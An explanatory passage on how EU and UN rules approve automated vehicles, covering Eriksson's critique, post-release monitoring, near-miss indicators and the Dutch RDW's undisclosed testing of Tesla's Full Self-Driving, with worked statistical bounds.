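Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU's approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how autonomous vehicles will behave. Laboratory tests cannot fully verify their behaviour in traffic, so the EU restricts where they may drive, tests the whole vehicle in selected scenarios, and relies on road tests and surveillance after release. In Eriksson's view, this approach removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects in a continuously extended laboratory.

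Regulators do not claim to have removed the uncertainty before approval. The EU regulation requires all manufacturers to collect data from vehicles in service and to have a process for correcting problems. Those who depart from its standard test parameters must also support their assumptions with such data. The case for monitoring is that very low failure rates are impractical to establish before release, and that real traffic contains situations missing from every scenario list. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) also calls the UN rules a beginning rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology.

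A rough calculation supports both sides. Suppose 1,500 vehicles of one type each drive 12 hours a day, about 6.6 million hours a year in total. At the indicative EU rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would cause 0.66 deaths a year on average. If the true rate were ten times as high, they would cause 6.6, and the authority's monitoring would almost certainly expose the error that the approval tests had missed. The limit on registrations would also keep the harm far below what an unlimited release would cause. But about six more people would have died than at the indicative rate, which is Eriksson's point.

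Near misses could give an earlier warning. The European Commission tested possible indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs. The better of the two indicators with published results was the distance to the vehicle in front. It would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is useful for spotting a trend across a fleet, but most individual alarms would probably be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes.

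### A verdict that outsiders cannot check

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Despite its name, this is a driver-assistance system that requires close human attention, so neither R185 nor the EU's rules for driverless vehicles apply to it. Under the UN regulation on driver assistance, No. 171, the driver is always responsible for controlling the vehicle.

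Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that RDW has refused to explain how it evaluated the system or why it concluded that the system was safe. RDW told them that publishing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Tesla had been pressing for confidentiality since late 2024. RDW said that it did not rely on Tesla's own statistics and carried out "extensive testing" on tracks and public roads, but it did not specify how it measured safety. European experts on vehicle-safety law told the reporters that RDW was withholding far too much.

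Testing described only as "extensive" may have been excellent, but an outsider cannot tell. The word could describe 30 randomly chosen drives without a failure, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, or 3,000 such drives, which are compatible with a rate of up to only 0.1%. An outsider would need to know the number of drives, how the testers chose the routes, and in which weather they drove.

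The definition of a failure matters just as much for a system with a human supervisor. Suppose the car completes 1,000 drives without a collision, but in 50 of them the driver has to intervene to prevent one. If only collisions count as failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If necessary interventions count too, the failure rate is about 5%. The first figure describes the car together with an attentive test driver, who may be much more alert than an ordinary owner after a month of uneventful trips.

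Outsiders could face the same problem with driverless vehicles. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer keeps the detailed safety analysis, including the validation plans and results, and lets the authority inspect it. Some of this material deserves protection because it can reveal how a product works, and because a manufacturer that knows the exact test cases in advance could tune its software to pass them. But an authority could publish the range of conditions tested, how it chose them, what counted as a failure, and the number of runs and failures, while keeping the software and the individual test cases secret.
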